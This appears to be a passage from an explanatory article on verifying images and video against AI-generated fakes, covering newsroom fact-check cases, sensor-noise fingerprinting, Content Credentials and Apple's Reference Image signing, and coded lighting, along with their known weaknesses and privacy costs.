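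The Maduro photographs appeared in January 2026, after American forces seized the Venezuelan leader. The New York Times noticed strange windows on an aircraft and found that Maduro wore different clothes in two of the pictures. These oddities did not prove that the pictures were fake, but the newspaper decided that even a small chance of fabrication was enough to reject pictures from unknown sources. A newsroom can decline to publish a picture without deciding whether it is genuine, but a court, or a platform that labels pictures as fake, can't avoid that decision as easily.

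Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, consulted Lyu and Farid about the clip of an explosion in a room, and both found evidence of AI generation. Lyu pointed to a doorframe that warped, a map board that seemed to expand and contract, and monitors that stayed still during the blast. These are physical errors, because a rigid board must keep its shape and an explosion that strong should shake the monitors. Anyone can see all three by replaying the clip, without taking measurements.

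Only the first two cases in the table involved measuring a path or a shadow. The seven cases aren't a random sample, since most concern one war and several became news because they were difficult or had spread widely. Even if they were random, two out of seven would be consistent with anything from 8% to 64% of all fact-checks. The cases show that newsrooms sometimes use physical measurements and that they combine them with other evidence. They can't show how often newsrooms do so, or whether the practice is growing.

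In ImageWhisperer's much larger count, described earlier, old or out-of-context media outnumbered AI-made media in early 2026. That may explain why measurement seems uncommon, since a search for an earlier copy is usually the quickest way to expose an old video. Platform labels are of limited help in identifying AI-made media. Craig Silverman, a co-founder of the investigations publication Indicator, told Weatherbed that the major platforms have largely failed to keep their promises to label AI-generated content.

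Some investigators are trying to make physical reasoning part of routine work. Henk van Ess, who trains journalists in verification, built ImageWhisperer's checking tool, which combines language models with Google's image analysis and applies physical principles that experts taught him. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), the tool reports when it can't reach an answer. That reduces the risk of wrong verdicts, but GIJN gives no false alarm rate.

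### Speed and trust

Making a fake can take far less time than checking one. A journalist writing for GIJN took a few minutes to make a realistic doorbell-camera video of a masked attacker with OpenAI's video generator, Sora. The Minab checks took several newsrooms and outside experts about a day. Scientific American, introducing an interview with Farid, warns that the damage is done by the time anyone disproves a fake.

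After US federal agents shot dead Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026, Bellingcat published each finding as soon as it had verified it. Its founder, Eliot Higgins, told Columbia Journalism Review that he expected false statements from the government, so the group did not wait 24 hours to finish an article. This gives the public reliable information early but leaves colleagues less time to find mistakes.

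Browne puts more emphasis on slow cross-checking. In the Reuters Institute's *New York Times’ Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations*, he describes plotting each video on a map and a timeline. Several videos from one strike in Iran appeared online within about half an hour of one another. Once Browne had worked out where they were filmed, he could tell that a school and the military site beside it were hit in the same first wave. He expects verifying pictures, and especially sound, to become "extremely challenging" and worries that shrinking newsrooms will not be able to afford the work.

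Many investigators now find it harder to prove that a recording is genuine than to expose a fake. Imogen Piper of The Washington Post says that she is more concerned with "how we prove to people that something is real" than with exposing fakes. Higgins told Weatherbed that convincing fakes have given people an excuse to dismiss real footage. Sceptical readers can repeat a physical measurement, but it may not persuade someone who distrusts the newsroom and won't repeat it.

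The outside records that investigators need are also becoming less dependable. Alison Killing of the Financial Times told Columbia Journalism Review that far less footage emerges from Iran and Gaza than from earlier wars in Syria and Ukraine, which leaves fewer videos to compare. In April 2026, the satellite company Planet Labs stopped releasing daily pictures of the Middle East. In July, Google added an image generator to Google Earth, then quickly reversed the decision after an outcry. The tool let people create false satellite pictures, which can mislead investigators who rely on them to check other material.

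Van Ess considers small edits to real photographs the hardest fakes to spot. His example is an atrocity photograph in which someone has changed only the badge on a soldier's uniform. The shadows, perspective and weather would remain correct, so the photograph would almost certainly pass physical checks. An investigator would be more likely to expose the edit by finding the original or another picture of the same soldier.

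Farid has become more pessimistic about the tools. In July 2026, Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* reported his view that fakes could now evade tools he had created. In October, CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reported his estimate that half of the widely viewed content on the internet is fake. That figure is far harder to test than a verdict on one video, because it depends on how "content" and "fake" are defined.

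Farid also has a commercial interest in the subject as co-founder and chief science officer of GetReal Security, which develops techniques to detect manipulated media (Commonwealth Club, 2025). Warnings about the number of fakes could help the company, though admitting that his own tools are falling behind probably doesn't. Anyone with the video can check the Minab result independently by plotting the missile's path again.

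### Why case reports give no error rate

Published cases tend to be the ones that produced a clear answer or concerned an important event. Inconclusive checks usually go unreported, though The New York Times described one in its account of the Maduro photographs.

The same few experts also appear repeatedly in these cases. Farid and Lyu both examined the Minab clip and Full Fact's explosion case, and Farid analysed the Kerry composite, the World Press Photo winner and the Harris crowd. Their success is weak evidence of how well a local reporter with a free shadow calculator would do. Browne has seen people in major international newsrooms reach wrong conclusions because they did not fully understand this kind of analysis.

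In many cases nobody learns the truth. A second view of the same impact supported the Minab verdict, but the F-35 video had no comparable confirmation when FlightGlobal examined it, so that case could not count as either a success or a failure.

Even if later evidence confirmed all 20 of an examiner's published verdicts, the examiner's true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. That calculation assumes the 20 were a random selection of the examiner's work. To measure the error rate properly, newsrooms would have to record every check before the outcome was known, including those that reached no verdict, and compare the records with any later evidence.

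## Deployed systems: sensor records and signed metadata at capture

Investigators had to work out from the picture where and at what time of day the Minab missile clip was filmed. A phone can record its location and the time as it films, along with other measurements that an examiner can compare with the picture.

### What a device can record

| Record | What an examiner can compare it with |
|---|---|
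| Time and GPS position | The sun, the weather archive, landmarks |
| Compass heading and tilt | The direction of shadows, the height of the horizon |
| Acceleration and rotation | Camera shake in the video |
| Depth | The layout of the scene |
| Nearby Wi-Fi networks and phone masts | Maps of where those networks are |
| Exposure time, aperture and ISO (sensitivity setting) | The brightness of the claimed scene |

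Anyone can change the metadata in an ordinary file with free software, and social media sites tend to remove it. An examiner therefore has to test the metadata as part of the claim, as they would test a caption.

Camera shake can be used to check a video against the phone's motion-sensor record. When a phone turns through a small angle θ, in radians, distant points near the centre of the picture shift by about f θ pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. If f is 1,000 and the motion sensor records turns of 0.10, −0.05 and 0.20 degrees between successive frames, the background should shift by 1.7, −0.9 and 3.5 pixels. Over several hundred frames, the sensor readings and the background shifts should rise and fall together. A generated clip with a motion log copied from another recording would not show this match.

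Comparing the shake in a video with the phone's motion log requires an app that saves the log, which most camera apps don't do. Stabilisation software removes much of the shake from the picture, so a genuine clip can fail the test unless the app also records the corrections. Footage from a tripod has no shake to compare. A fake clip that shows a still view could pass if someone plays it on a screen and films it with a hand-held phone, because the picture of the screen shakes in time with the phone.

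Exposure settings show roughly how bright the scene was. For a normally exposed photograph, the brightness is proportional to

N² ÷ (t S)

where N is the aperture's f-number, t the exposure time in seconds and S the ISO. Photographers' usual setting for a sunlit scene is f/16 and 1/100 of a second at ISO 100, which gives 256. If the caption says "midday sun" but the metadata list f/1.8, 1/50 of a second and ISO 800, the result is 0.20. The camera met about 1,260 times less light than the caption implies, so either the caption or the metadata must be wrong. A phone with the same f/1.8 lens would need about 1/4,000 of a second at ISO 50 in full sun.

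The same calculation can expose a photographed screen, because a monitor showing a sunny street is typically tens of times dimmer than the street. But a dark filter, deep shade or a deliberately bright exposure also changes the result, and a phone that merges several frames may record the settings of only one. A forger who knows the formula can also edit the metadata to list settings that match the image.

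### The sensor noise fingerprint

Some evidence of the camera is in the pixels themselves and survives when the metadata are gone. No two pixels on a sensor respond to light in quite the same way. One may read 1% too high in every photograph the camera takes. The pattern of these differences is the sensor noise fingerprint (PRNU), and examiners match it in five steps:

1. They collect 20 or more photographs known to come from the camera. A program smooths each one to estimate the scene without noise, then subtracts the smoothed version from the original. What remains is the noise.
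2. For each pixel, the program calculates K = Σ(R × D) ÷ Σ(D²), where R is the noise and D the smoothed brightness in each photograph. If a pixel reads 2 too high at a brightness of 200 and 1 too high at 100, K is (400 + 100) ÷ (40,000 + 10,000), or 1%.
3. It subtracts the average of each column and row, which removes patterns that the electronics of many cameras share.
4. It extracts the noise from the disputed photograph and correlates it with the fingerprint, first with the two aligned and then at every possible shift.
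5. It divides the squared correlation in the aligned position by the average squared correlation elsewhere. If the aligned correlation is ten times the typical size, the score is 100. Examiners have usually treated a score above 60 as a match.

PRNU-based source identification worked extremely well on older devices. *A leak in PRNU based source identification* (Iuliani, Fontani and Piva, 2020) cites an AUC of 0.99 and fewer than one false match in 1,000 comparisons. It also cites a 2011 federal case in Alabama, United States v. Railey, as an example of the method's use in court.

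Iuliani and colleagues then tested newer devices with more than 33,000 photographs from Flickr, comparing each camera's fingerprint with photographs from other cameras of the same model. For 12 of 13 iPhone models, the false alarm rate was below 1%. It was 18% for Samsung's Galaxy S10 at one resolution, 29% for Huawei's P20 Pro and 99% for the Fujifilm X-T30. The X-T30 is a dedicated camera whose files contain serial numbers, so the researchers could confirm that the cameras were different. A higher threshold would not solve the problem, because false matches often scored well above the typical true match.

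Processing inside the device likely causes the false matches, since it can leave the same pattern in photographs from many phones. Most of the false matches on the iPhone 11 Pro involved portrait mode, which blurs the background artificially. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) traces false matches on several Galaxy phones to a diagonal pattern and reports that using raw images, which skip most of the processing, avoids the false matches.

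In *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026) try to remove the shared pattern's effect. They score a photograph against the suspected phone, then subtract the photograph's average score against other phones with the same model and software. The table shows how many true matches each method found among 30 recent phones when it wrongly matched 5% of the comparisons with other phones.

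| Phone | Usual score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 10 Pro XL | 52.5% | 77.5% |
| Pixel 10 Pro | 50.8% | 60.0% |
| Galaxy S25 Ultra, three software versions | 30.0% to 51.7% | 44.0% to 70.0% |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, three software versions | 11.2% to 32.5% | 77.5% to 93.8% |

In the worst case, a match by the usual score would multiply the odds that this particular phone took the picture by only 2.2 (0.112 ÷ 0.05). The corrected score raises that factor to 19 for the same phones. But no group had more than six phones, and the correction assumes the true camera is one of the candidates. Loison and colleagues say the correction isn't ready for real cases, and a 5% false alarm rate is too high for a court.

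A sensor fingerprint can also expose editing. If a photograph matches a camera's fingerprint everywhere except around one person, someone may have pasted the person in, though artificial blur could have the same effect. A missing fingerprint is weak evidence that a picture is generated, since phone processing or heavy compression can hide the fingerprint in a real photograph. Forgers can imitate a fingerprint, so a match does not prove that the camera took the picture.

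### What Content Credentials sign

A digital signature makes later changes to metadata detectable. Under the Content Credentials standard (C2PA), a camera calculates a hash of the picture, a short code that changes if even one pixel changes. It puts the hash in a record with details such as the time and the device, then signs the record with a secret key. The manufacturer or another authority vouches for that key with a certificate. Compatible editing programs can add a signed entry describing any edit made to the picture.

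The viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature and certificate. The result is yes or no, unlike the score from a fingerprint or a shadow test. A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since a device with that key signed it. It doesn't show that the event was real, because a camera will also sign a photograph of a staged scene or of a fake image on a screen. It also doesn't show that the caption is true or that the camera's clock was right.

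The timing of the signature also matters. Apple (2026) criticises C2PA systems for signing only after the camera's software has processed the picture, because an attacker who controls that software could alter the image before it is signed. Apple has a competing product, but the criticism applies to any system that signs after processing.

Apple's product, Reference Image, arrived with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026 and works as follows:

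1. The phone restarts its main camera sensor in a special mode that prevents the sensor's own software from changing the pixels.
2. The sensor signs the raw pixel data immediately after capture. A separate security chip signs the few details that come from elsewhere, such as the zoom.
3. The phone adds two signed timestamps from Apple's servers, one from before the capture and one from after it. It fetches a new one about every 15 minutes on average.
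4. If the photographer chooses, the phone sends this "digital negative" to Apple's servers, which check the signatures, apply the minimum processing needed for viewing and sign the result.

The two timestamps prove the capture time more reliably than a phone's clock, and about as precisely as the best shadow check. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, points out that the system doesn't rely on location. The place given in a caption therefore still needs checking, and a proven time makes it easier to check against the sun. The light processing should also help examiners measure shading.

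### Adoption in cameras and phones

Leica and Nikon began adding Content Credentials in 2022, and Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025). Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones attached them only to AI-edited pictures.

Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, write that Google's Pixel 10 phones were the first to attach signed metadata to every photograph taken with their built-in camera app. In May 2026, Canon began offering a system to news organisations for two professional camera models, starting in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (Canon, 2026). Stout, in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*, reports that Sony has opened its verification service to individual photographers.

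Coverage still has large gaps. As of December 2026, Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* covers still photographs but not video. Apple's Reference Image is off by default. According to Apple's launch announcement (2026), it would not be available in China at first, and phones in the European Union could display reference images but not take them.

Many credentials are also lost before the file reaches the viewer. In 2025, Washington Post journalists attached credentials to an AI-generated video, and every major platform they tried removed them, according to Scientific American's *The new forensic science of proving what’s real*.

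### Photographed screens and false signatures

The simplest way to get a genuine signature on a fake is to photograph it on a screen, and depth measurements can catch this. The formula for a moving camera, f b ÷ Z, also gives the shift between pictures from two lenses a distance b apart. If the lenses are 1 centimetre apart and f is 1,000 pixels, every part of a flat screen half a metre away shifts by 20 pixels. In a real street, a person 2 metres away shifts by 5 pixels and a building 20 metres away by half a pixel.

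Sony uses depth information to check that the subject was three-dimensional and not a picture on a screen. A genuine photograph of a poster or painting would also look flat, so failing this check does not by itself show that an image is fabricated. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud checks look for photographed screens. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the same problem when the design came out.

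Internal checks remain useful on signed footage. Scientific American describes an imagined case, set in 2030, in which a forger puts a suspect's face on a gunman, then films the result from a screen with a phone that signs its recordings. The signature is valid, but a faint rhythmic shimmer shows that the phone filmed a screen, because the screen refreshes out of step with the phone's camera. The shimmer doesn't prove the footage is fake, since someone might film a security monitor to save a real recording.

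A camera can also sign a picture that it did not take. Nikon added credentials to its Z6III on 27 August 2025. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reports that within days Adam Horshack, a user of the photography forum DPReview, found that the camera's multiple-exposure function would sign an image from another camera. Nikon told users in an email, published in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*, that it had confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service.

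Nikon then revoked every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Early adopters' authentic photographs lost their proof of origin along with any false ones. Revocation also works only if the viewer's software checks for it, which the available verification tools did not do by default, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains. Horshack's test images failed verification once he enabled that check.

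The Pixel's camera app has the highest security rating that the C2PA programme defines, but Buchanan (2026) showed in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* that people can forge its credentials. A valid signature is therefore strong evidence, but how strong depends on the device, and an examiner should still test the picture when the stakes are high.

### Capture apps for human-rights evidence

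Human-rights groups built signing tools long before camera makers did. Gregory's organisation, WITNESS, and the Guardian Project, a group of software developers, began this work about fifteen years ago, when people were dismissing real footage from Syria as false. It became ProofMode, an app for taking trustworthy photographs and video. The two groups wanted every camera to have such a mode and discussed this with several large companies, including Apple around 2016, but Gregory says they were too early.

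Some apps take the picture themselves, so they can store sensor records with it and protect both from later changes. Some of these apps also check whether the picture was taken of a screen. eyeWitness to Atrocities, which the International Bar Association launched in 2015, lets users send the original to the organisation, which keeps a secure copy. In 2018 a military court in the Democratic Republic of the Congo convicted two militia commanders of crimes against humanity, and the trial evidence included photographs taken with the app.

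One trial is weak evidence of how other courts will treat such material. Sandra Ristovska, who founded the Visual Evidence Lab at the University of Colorado, told CU Boulder (2026) that American courts lack clear guidelines for using video as evidence. A signed sensor log can help a witness show where a file came from and that nobody has changed it, but a court still needs other evidence about what happened in front of the camera.

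### Lamps with a hidden flicker

Signatures protect a recording only if the person filming has the right device. The organiser of a speech who can't control which phones the audience uses can still control the lighting. *Noise-Coded Illumination* (Michael, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes lamps that flicker very slightly in a random pattern, which every camera in the room records. Unlike ordinary mains flicker, this pattern is known only to the organiser.

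To read the code from one pixel, an analyst calculates

r = Σ(c × y) ÷ Σ(c²)

where c is the lamp's code in each frame and y is the pixel's brightness. The result, r, shows how much of the lamp's light that part of the scene reflects towards the camera. In this invented example, someone has pasted a sign into the video.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp's code | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | |
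| Real wall | 100.5 | 99.5 | 100.5 | 100.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 0.5 |
| Pasted sign | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The wall and the sign look equally bright to a viewer. When the analyst makes a picture from the values of r, the wall appears as if lit only by that lamp and the sign is black. Real footage is much noisier, so most of the experiments used about 450 frames, or 15 seconds at 30 frames a second.

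The code also shows when each part of a video was recorded. Each stretch of video should match one stretch of the code, so a cut appears as a jump in the code and slowed footage as a change in its pace. In a staged television interview, Michael and colleagues replaced an answer with words from an earlier sound check, and the code showed that those words were recorded before the question.

If each lamp has a different code, the analyst can recover a separate picture of the scene as lit by each lamp. A shadow that the ceiling lights wash out in the video may be clear in the picture for a side lamp, but a pasted object casts no such shadow. Even a forger who learned the codes would have to produce correct shading and shadows for every lamp.

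The team tested the method in nine real scenes. At one public event, an audience of more than 100 people did not notice the flicker. The code varies between 2 and 9 cycles a second, slow enough for ordinary video to record and fast enough not to trigger a camera's automatic exposure. The team used a commercial LED lamp that cost under $50, slightly modified and fitted with a cheap controller. Computer and television screens can carry the code without modification.

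Outdoors, sunlight drowned out the code in the picture as a whole, but the analysts recovered it from shaded patches. Constant movement blurs the recovered pictures, and they show nothing useful where the coded light doesn't reach. Heavy compression damages these pictures before it damages the timing. The method is also poor at detecting edits that only lighten or darken a surface, because multiplying a pixel's brightness by a constant preserves the flicker. Michael and colleagues mostly measured how clearly they could recover the signal, so a newsroom can't tell from their results how often the method would flag genuine clips.

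The lamps protect only video recorded where they are installed, so they suit press rooms and debate halls but not a street in Minab. Somebody also has to keep the codes secret and decide who may use them to check a video. If only a politician's staff hold the codes, a journalist can't use them to check an embarrassing clip that the staff call fake.

An earlier system by Gerstner and Farid checks video calls by changing the colour of part of the screen and tracking the effect in the video. Such a check may be more useful against a live impostor than looking for a heartbeat.

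### Privacy and recordings without credentials

The records that make a video easier to verify can also endanger the person who filmed it. GPS positions and the names of nearby networks can reveal where a witness lives. A sensor noise fingerprint can link an anonymous video to photographs on the same person's public account, even if the video and photographs have lost their metadata.

Newer systems reduce some of these risks. Apple puts the same signature on every reference image, so an outsider can't tell whether two of them came from one phone. This protects the photographer only as long as Apple's servers work as promised, and some developers quoted by InfoQ consider that dependence a weakness. Google also says it designed its certificates with privacy in mind. A witness may still prefer to remove all records from a file, but then has less evidence to offer if someone calls it fake.

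A missing credential is stronger evidence of fabrication when more genuine recordings carry credentials. Suppose that 10% of genuine recordings and 1% of fakes reach the viewer with valid credentials. A valid credential then multiplies the odds that a recording is genuine by 10, but a missing one multiplies the odds of fabrication by only 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1. If the share of genuine recordings with valid credentials rose to 90% and the share of fakes stayed at 1%, a missing credential would multiply the odds of fabrication by 9.9.

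Wider adoption would therefore give viewers a better reason to doubt recordings without credentials, including some genuine ones. Those genuine recordings would come disproportionately from people with older or cheaper phones, people in places where the features are not available, and witnesses who removed the records for their own safety. Checks of shadows, landmarks and other footage of the same event would matter even more for these recordings than they do now.
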